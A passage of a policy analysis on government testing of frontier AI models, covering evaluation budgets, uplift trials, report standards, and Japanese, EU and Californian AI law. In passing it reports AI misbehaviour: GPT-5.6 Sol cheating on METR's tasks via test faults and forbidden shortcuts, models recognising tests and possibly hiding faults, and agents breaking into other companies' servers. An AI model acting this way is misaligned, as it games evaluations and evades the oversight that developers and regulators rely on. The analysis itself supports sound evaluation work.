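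The two leading developers want more government testing in some respects. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Anthropic went further when it lost access to its own market in June. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Self-interest partly explains this, since a company that has just received an export letter will naturally prefer a procedure with rules. Even so, Anthropic asked for the government to have binding power over it because informal power was too unpredictable.

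Many critics worry about political control of the testers. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites an October report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to the science adviser and the national cyber director. The administration has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News, some critics fear that the closer ties could lead to findings being altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the testers influence and money.

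Both could happen. The testers would remain independent of the developers, as the third condition requires, but they would work for people who had just announced an accord with those developers and wanted it to look successful. NISA's officials at least had a separate agency. If CAISI's staff found a serious fault a week before a launch, they would now need White House support to delay it, and a refusal would leave no public record.

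Budd's letter shows that demand for openness extends beyond the administration's opponents. He supported the NSA's role and praised the effort to secure critical systems, but argued that published findings help other researchers and companies. Protect Democracy makes a legal case for openness, arguing that courts cannot review a decision they cannot identify and that a company officials leave out of a programme cannot find out why.

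The complaint is one side's case, and some of its allegations are made "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff cannot yet prove them. But the plaintiff is asking for less than its rhetoric about a secret regime might suggest. It wants to know which companies take part, what they have agreed to, and how officials choose the partners who get early access. It is not asking for the classified benchmarks or the threshold for a covered frontier model. The government could publish everything the plaintiff wants without revealing any test questions.

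## Experiments on what a limited AI test can miss

A developer that agrees to a test can still negotiate the terms. It chooses which version of the model the testers get and whether the safeguards are on. It can also limit their time, their computing power and what they learn about the model's history. The best evidence on how much these terms matter is about computing power, because testers can vary it while keeping everything else the same.

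### How long the model may work

Recent models work through a hard task in many steps, trying something, checking the result and correcting mistakes. Each step uses tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and testers normally stop the model after a fixed number of them. This keeps tests cheap and easy to compare. Until late 2025 the limit rarely changed the result, because most models soon got stuck and extra tokens didn't help.

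UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports tests in which UK AISI and Irregular, a security company, gave models much higher limits than usual on cyberattack tasks, up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns. The models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same amount.

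A later analysis, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, reports how one recent model's 80% time horizon changed with the number of tokens available per task. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes 80% of the time. It rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million.

This changes the conclusion about risk only if the danger threshold falls between the two tests' results. Suppose an agency asked developers to hold back any model with a horizon above two hours. This model would pass the small test and fail the large one. If the threshold were 30 minutes or eight hours, both tests would give the same answer.

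The larger figure better indicates what a criminal could do, because the extra computing is cheap. At the 50-million limit, an average run cost UK AISI around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in one UK AISI study would cost about $3,550. Even CAISI could afford that, so a low limit is more likely due to habit or the terms of access than to a lack of money.

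The four hours are approximate because UK AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. But both figures use the same human times, so errors in them are unlikely to explain a sixfold gap. The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Over the past year's models, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so an agency that kept its old limit would underestimate new models by a growing margin.

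### Where more computing does not help

These results come from cyberattack tasks, and results differ in other subjects. In another UK AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the limits on five other tests for six models. The table gives the average gain over the usual limit.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
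|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 problems and results varied widely between models. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the limits were already generous. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model had stopped improving within the usual limit.

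Other researchers have also found uneven effects. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (January 2026) found that a much larger budget barely improved one model's results on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Given its date, the paper may have tested models that predate the change UK AISI noticed. *Beyond Success Rate* (July 2026) found that larger budgets helped on Cybench but made no meaningful difference on a defensive test, in which the model investigates an attack.

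No single limit therefore suits every test. It is sensible to keep raising the limit until the score levels off, and UK AISI is trying to work out the lowest limit that would be informative for each kind of task. If an access agreement fixes a low limit in advance, testers cannot keep raising it.

The number of attempts allowed also affects scores. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit more than one answer, scores rose on all five tests, by between 6 and 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points if the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 if it did not. Which condition is more realistic depends on the danger. A hacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked, while someone following bad advice in a biology laboratory may not find out for weeks. Counting a model's best answer can also overstate its ability. When the researchers counted only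 the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the tests.

### Which version, and what comes with it

A developer may still be changing a model while outsiders test it. Anthropic gave UK AISI two successive versions of Mythos Preview. The newer one became the first model to complete both of UK AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks, one of which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. This was not a controlled experiment, and changes in the test set-up may explain part of the difference. Still, an agency that had tested only the earlier version would have had a genuine but outdated result. Carmakers that modified their vehicles for crash tests deliberately created a similar gap between the product tested and the product sold.

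*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, criticises reports that give results only for models with their safeguards on. Such results understate the danger if someone later gets past the safeguards, as Amazon and others did with Fable 5.

METR had unusually full access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). OpenAI provided the final version and one without guardrails, let METR read the model's raw reasoning, and told METR about incidents inside the company. METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon on software tasks, but the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden shortcuts. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

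| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A tester who saw only the final scores might have reported the last one, so poor access can lead testers to overestimate a model's capabilities as well as underestimate them.

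METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise places the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, though it treats the model as "High" for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical risk. The two assessments are not fully independent, because METR used some of OpenAI's data.

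METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misconduct was easy to see and that OpenAI had reported it. It would worry more about a later model with few visible faults, which might be better behaved or just better at hiding them. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so good behaviour during a test is weaker evidence of how they behave otherwise. METR thinks testers could not distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its faults through an ordinary pre-deployment test, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

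### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

Most of these tests measure what a model can do by itself. For biological weapons, the concern is often how much a model would help a person, which researchers call uplift. Measuring uplift requires human participants, including a comparison group without access to the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI models and then worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight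 weeks. The five tasks imitated the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, so an agency that relied on those tests would probably have overestimated how much the models could help a beginner. The participants' records suggest some reasons. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes a novice may not notice. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

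The models may have helped despite the null result. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

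The trial also produced signs of modest help from AI. The AI group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The trial cannot show how much the models of late 2026 would help, or how much any model would help a trained biologist.

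A trial like this does not fit into a short access window. Eight weeks is nearly twice the 30-day maximum in the American executive order, and recruiting people, obtaining ethical approval and analysing the data take additional time. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then OpenAI had released GPT-5.2. Two new models came out during the trial, and the researchers added them partway through. A trial large enough to give a clear answer would need more people and laboratory space, or more time.

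An agency could instead run long trials on models that are already on sale. When a new model arrived, it could use the short window to check whether the model was much better at the steps where novices had failed, such as choosing the right DNA fragments. That would still be a guess about what people would achieve with it, but a better one than a general biology quiz allows. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance on such evaluations on November 24, with comments open until February 22. ("SI" is the administration's "super intelligence".)

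### What a test report should contain

If a bigger budget can raise a score from 40 minutes to four hours, the score is of little use to an outsider who does not know the budget. UK AISI observed in March that some organisations reported the token and time limits on their tests, but not consistently. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments until the end of that month on a CAISI draft of voluntary practices, noted that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

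Some recent reports are informative. CAISI's 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, lists CAISI's own tests separately from the developer's reported results and describes the set-up in an appendix. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It gives the dates of the assessment and states whether the companies withheld anything important to its conclusions.

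The table lists what a reader would need in order to tell a real test from a superficial one.

| Item | What it helps a reader judge | A report that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, with safeguards on or off | Whether the result applies to the released model | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Token limit, number of attempts, and scores at several limits | Whether the model failed or ran out of room | McFadyen and colleagues |
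| Dates of the assessment | Whether the testers had to rush | METR's risk report |
| Who produced each result | How much rests on the developer's word | CAISI on GLM-5.2 |
| A comparison with people who lack the model | Whether the model adds any danger | Hong and colleagues |
| What the developer could remove or veto | Whether bad news could have appeared | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What the developer changed afterwards | Whether the test had consequences | OpenAI's 2025 account of the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent |

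Testers can report all of these items without publishing a dangerous answer or a secret question. A reader could fairly easily spot a superficial test from such a report, because it would list a guarded model, a tiny budget and a two-day window. The report could still be dishonest, so someone has to be able to check the details.

Readers are most likely to overlook the developer's veto over what the evaluator publishes. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its text. METR understood that this review was only a check for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

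Governments can publish this kind of report quickly when they want to. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) in July, within eleven days of the Chinese model's release. So CAISI was still publishing about Chinese models a month after Senator Budd complained that officials had told it to stop. American models get different treatment. METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, the day OpenAI began its limited preview. Officials were evaluating GPT-5.6 at about the same time, but the public still does not know which version they tested or how large a budget they used.

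## Japan's trial of guidance on AI developers and its turn to binding powers

In May 2025 Japan passed a law that applied administrative guidance to AI. Officials could investigate AI companies and advise them, but could not penalise a company that refused to cooperate. Some companies refused, and eighteen months later the government outlined a bill that would add orders and punishments.

### What the 2025 law lets officials do

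The law is usually called the AI Promotion Act. Only one of its 28 articles, Article 7, in effect addresses companies, according to *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers. Under that article, businesses that develop AI, offer it or build it into their own work are to cooperate with government policies.

FPF's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by a privacy think tank, describes this as a duty to "endeavor to cooperate", but FPF worked from a machine translation. The Cabinet Office (2025) wrote in its own summary of the law that businesses must cooperate. A company that refuses may therefore be breaking a duty, unlike one that turns down ordinary guidance. But refusing carries no penalty, much as a pub faced none in 2020 for ignoring a governor's instruction to close.

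Article 16 gives officials their part. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a Japanese news site's account of government papers, sets out what it allows:

1. Officials collect information on how people are developing and using AI.
2. They analyse cases in which someone developed or used AI for a wrongful purpose, or by inappropriate methods, and violated citizens' rights or interests.
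3. Based on the results, they give businesses guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures".

The last phrase probably adds little, though it sounds open-ended, because a Japanese agency normally needs a specific statute to impose a duty on anyone.

The second step does not suit pre-deployment testing well because it begins after a violation. An official could still ask a developer for early access to a model under the general power to collect information, but the developer could reply that nobody had been harmed.

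The government also published guidelines under the Act in December 2025. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) explains that the guidelines apply to overseas companies that provide AI in Japan, but do not define "appropriateness" or set mandatory standards. Each company is to take the voluntary measures that suit its circumstances.

### Why the law had no penalties

The Cabinet Office justified the law by noting that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many Japanese people were anxious about the technology. It wanted to make Japan the easiest country in the world for developing and using AI. According to FPF, Japan ranked only twelfth for private investment in AI, and the government feared that strict rules would discourage companies from experimenting. Officials also thought that detailed rules would soon be outdated, and that existing criminal and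 industry-specific laws could deal with much of the harm.

The expert panel that laid the groundwork for the law in December 2024 thought the state should regulate only where it could not expect companies to act voluntarily, according to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024). But the panel also wanted a law to secure developers' cooperation after a serious problem, as The Japan Times (2024) reported, and it wanted information from both foreign and domestic companies. Getting companies to answer questions was therefore one of the law's purposes from the beginning.

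The most likely sanction was publicly naming companies. FPF cites Japanese news reports that the government would probably be able to do this in serious cases, and suggests that it could be a powerful deterrent because Japanese businesses care so much about their reputation. That may be true of a Japanese bank that uses AI to assess loans, but it is less convincing for an American developer that earns most of its money outside Japan. Naming businesses had also sometimes backfired during the pandemic.

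Although the law had no penalties, a supplementary provision requires the government to review it and take any measures it finds necessary. By the logic of Segerson and Miceli's model, this threat gave companies a reason to cooperate, since refusing might make a stricter law more likely. The threat was weak at first because the government was advertising Japan as a place without strict rules.

### Grok, the unanswered surveys and early access

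The best-known use of guidance on AI came in January 2026, when the Cabinet Office asked X to stop its chatbot, Grok, from producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. X restricted Grok's image editing that month. But Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator had opened a formal investigation, so the Japanese request was at most one influence among several. American judges had the same difficulty attributing platforms' decisions to government requests in *Murthy v. Missouri*.

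Grok was also an easy case for guidance because the harm had already occurred, as in the cases Article 16 was written for, and anyone could check whether the chatbot was still producing the images. When the government asks a developer to examine an unreleased model for its ability to plan a cyberattack, no harm has occurred yet and the public cannot check whether the developer has complied.

Companies cooperated less when officials asked for information. In a draft of November 18, 2026, a government working group wrote that some businesses had not cooperated with surveys under Article 16. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), the draft does not identify the companies or the surveys. Readers therefore cannot tell how many companies refused, or whether they refused a routine questionnaire or an urgent question about a dangerous model. Even so, the government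 admitted that its request had failed, which agencies rarely do. It also withheld the companies' names, although it cited their conduct as an argument for new powers.

Japan's AI Safety Institute evaluates models, and in December 2025 a Liberal Democratic Party committee proposed that it become a body that developers worldwide commission to test frontier models before release. The party also wanted the institute to sign cooperation agreements with the main developers, and used UK AISI as the benchmark. The proposal describes the testing role as a goal, so the institute evidently did not have it yet. Six months later, a draft of the government's AI plan still listed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers as an aim. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that officials had Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind.

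There is no public record of the institute testing a leading American model before its release. A developer willing to share one might still hesitate because the White House could object, as it did over British testing in September.

Japan has more practice with administrative guidance than any other country, but it had little leverage over AI developers. An American developer does not need a permit to offer its chatbot in Japan.

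### The review that began in October 2026

In an AI plan approved in July 2026, the cabinet promised active and constant review of the law. A working group on the legal system met for the first time on October 28. It has seven members: three professors, two lawyers, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of the business federation Keidanren.

The minutes don't name the members who spoke. One member said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some places but not others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. Another asked whether officials could demand a report when a violation was only likely. A third pointed out that Japan's industry laws mostly deal with how people use AI, so nothing governs the stage when companies build models and experiment with them. The worst incidents of 2026 occurred at that stage.

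Members were also worried about going too far:

- A company that cannot tell whether a rule covers it may become overcautious.
- If the government cannot enforce its rules abroad, Japanese companies will bear most of the burden.
- Nobody may be able to find the developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.
- The amount of computing used in training is a poor long-term measure of danger, because capable models will need less of it.

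The last objection led to a proposal that the law also classify models by testing what they can do. This would be more accurate, but officials would have to test a model, or trust its developer's tests, to find out whether the law applied to it. Trusting developers' tests would give them a reason to run weak ones, since a low score would exempt a model from the law.

On November 11 the group's secretariat proposed a narrow law. The secretariat sorted AI by performance and type of risk, and concluded that only high-performance models with certain specific risks strongly needed binding rules. For these, it proposed a duty to take safety measures, reports to the government, official recommendations and orders backed by penalties. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else.

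### What the companies asked for

The group heard from six companies that day: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the United States. The Cabinet Office published four of their written submissions but withheld those from Sakana AI and OpenAI.

Anthropic called developers' voluntary efforts insufficient and supported clear rules and government oversight for the most advanced developers, including mandatory reports on serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept one evaluation and one report for each model, which would save developers much duplicated work. But if the single evaluation were the American one, Japan would have to rely on a test whose framework is secret.

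Google warned against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties before a model's release. It wanted incident reporting limited mostly to cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably not have had to tell the government that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, even though the same model might have gone on sale in Japan a few weeks later. Google's concern about duplicate paperwork is reasonable, since companies already report cyber incidents under other rules. Its objection to duties before release is more serious, because a duty to test a model is most useful then.

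SB Intuitions, the AI subsidiary of telecoms group SoftBank, wanted officials to ask only for the information they needed and to protect trade secrets. It also argued that the rules had to work the same way wherever a provider or its servers were, because otherwise companies that took safety measures in Japan would pay for them while foreign rivals did not.

The draft of November 18 accommodated many of these requests, as 日本時事新聞 observed. Under it, Japan would align its rules with those abroad, protect trade secrets, avoid duplicate reports and cover foreign services. Most of this is sensible policy, so it doesn't prove regulatory capture. The draft's caution is clearer from its list of reports, which included reports on serious harm and reports on request, but not the stricter duty of regular risk reports that Anthropic, one of the companies facing regulation, had suggested.

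### The bill outline of November 27

The government's AI strategy panel outlined the bill on November 27. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), which carries a Jiji Press story, reports that providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The government could make recommendations, issue orders and punish companies that disobeyed the orders. The government plans to finish the bill soon and submit it to parliament.

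A Kyodo report, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) summarised, describes the safety measures in more detail. A company would have to make its model refuse questions whose answers could help terrorists, such as how to build a biological weapon. It would also have to prevent unexpected behaviour such as breaking into another company's servers, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done that summer. Neither account mentions a duty to let the government or any other outsider test a model before release.

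The rules would apply to high-performance services whose number of users in Japan reaches a threshold the government has yet to settle. The November draft had also suggested exempting companies that only build someone else's regulated model into their own products, because the original provider is in a better position to make the model safe. This partly addresses the worry about Japanese companies, many of which use American models.

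Under what the working group called "indirect" penalties, officials who found a developer's safeguards inadequate would first recommend improvements, then order them, and only then seek a punishment. Having poor safeguards would not itself be an offence. This sequence is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid and to the way Japan handles car recalls. It is fair to developers when nobody can say exactly what an adequate safeguard is. Some members had raised the possibility of emergency orders and immediate punishment where lives were at risk, but the November draft rejected direct penalties for developing or using AI.

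The indirect approach suits the problem of the unanswered surveys. When a company ignores a demand for a report, the refusal is obvious, and officials can punish it without judging anything technical.

It would do less for the quality of safety tests. Take the invented figures from the theory section, in which a real test costs $200 million and a superficial one costs $20 million. Suppose that officials who detect a superficial test simply order the developer to run a real one, and that the developer obeys. Being caught costs it $200 million, which it would have spent anyway on an honest test. The expected cost of starting with a superficial test is therefore

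$20 million + chance of detection × $200 million.

At a 20% chance of detection, that comes to $60 million, far less than a real test. The superficial test remains cheaper until the chance of detection reaches 90%. In the earlier example, where detection cost the developer $1,000 million, the threshold was only 18%. Bad publicity, a lost contract or having to withdraw a popular product during the second test would lower the 90% threshold. But a penalty for disobeying an order does not by itself give a developer much reason to test properly the first time.

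Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) and prison terms of up to a year. These figures are provisional, since neither the Jiji story nor the summary of Kyodo's report gives any. Faisal also reports that officials could inspect companies, punish false reports and publicly name companies that ignored a recommendation, and that the AI Safety Institute would assess whether safeguards were adequate. The inspections and assessments would matter more than the fine, which a large developer could easily afford. They would raise the chance of detection, provided that the institute had enough skilled staff and access to a version of the model without its safeguards.

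### Reaching a developer in California

The working group insisted in its draft that the law should naturally cover foreign services that people in Japan use to a certain extent, but such a law could be hard to enforce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have Japanese offices, so officials at least have somewhere to send an order. An overseas developer that offers its model only through a website could ignore the order, and the government would then have to block the service or give up.

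Blocking a service would hurt the people who rely on it. IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施，拟修订法律应对拒不配合的恶意企业* (2026), which summarises an earlier Kyodo report, notes that the government had not yet worked out how to protect Japanese users if it regulated American developers. The health ministry had a similar problem with Kaketsuken. The Kyodo report also describes the new orders as a way to deal with malicious companies that refuse to talk after something has gone wrong, which suggests that the government expects to keep using guidance with other companies.

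Japan's best hope may be that developers have to meet similar demands elsewhere. A company that already prepares an incident report for regulators in the EU or California can send a copy to Japan's government with little extra work. This is probably one reason the working group wanted to align its rules with foreign ones.

### What Europe and California can demand

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model itself and restrict the model's access to the European market, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

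The Act comes with a code of practice, which companies may sign to show how they comply. A signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report on a new model's risks and safeguards, and generally has to bring in independent evaluators. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, so the code resembles guidance, but a company that does not sign still has to meet the duties in the Act, whereas a company that ignored Japan's guidelines had no such duties.

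California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and, when it releases a new frontier model, a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part, though it need not use any. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days.

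The table compares these laws with Japan's. Europe and California identify the most capable models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

| Law | Main target | What officials can demand | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2025 Act | Businesses that develop or use AI | Cooperation, with no means of enforcing it | None |
| Japan, bill outline | High-performance services with enough users in Japan | Safety measures, incident reports, obedience to orders | Not settled |
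| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Documents, access to evaluate a model, changes or withdrawal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations | A published framework, model reports, incident reports | $1 million per violation |

For a developer with worldwide sales of $50 billion, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. That is about 2,400 times the fine that Faisal reports for Japan, and large enough to count as a serious loss in the testing condition.

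These powers are too new to have produced much. In October 2026, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* reported that the Commission had asked both companies how they contained and tested their models. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg story from December 4, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The Commission was following up on agent escapes that the companies had themselves disclosed. No Commission evaluation of a frontier model has become public, and no fine has either.

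The investigations may also be limited by a gap that the Japanese working group noticed. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the escapes. Japan's bill could have the same gap, because it would regulate services that already have users in Japan, and several of the models that broke into other systems were still being trained or tested.

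California's law has produced more documents by requiring developers to publish material that they used to publish only when they chose to. A company that skipped its model report, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, would now risk a fine. But developers still choose the tests, incident reports are confidential, and the emergency services office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. So far, American officials have obtained more testing time through the informal request that delayed GPT-5.6 than Europe or California is publicly known to have obtained through legislation. However, that request came less than two weeks after the export order against Anthropic.
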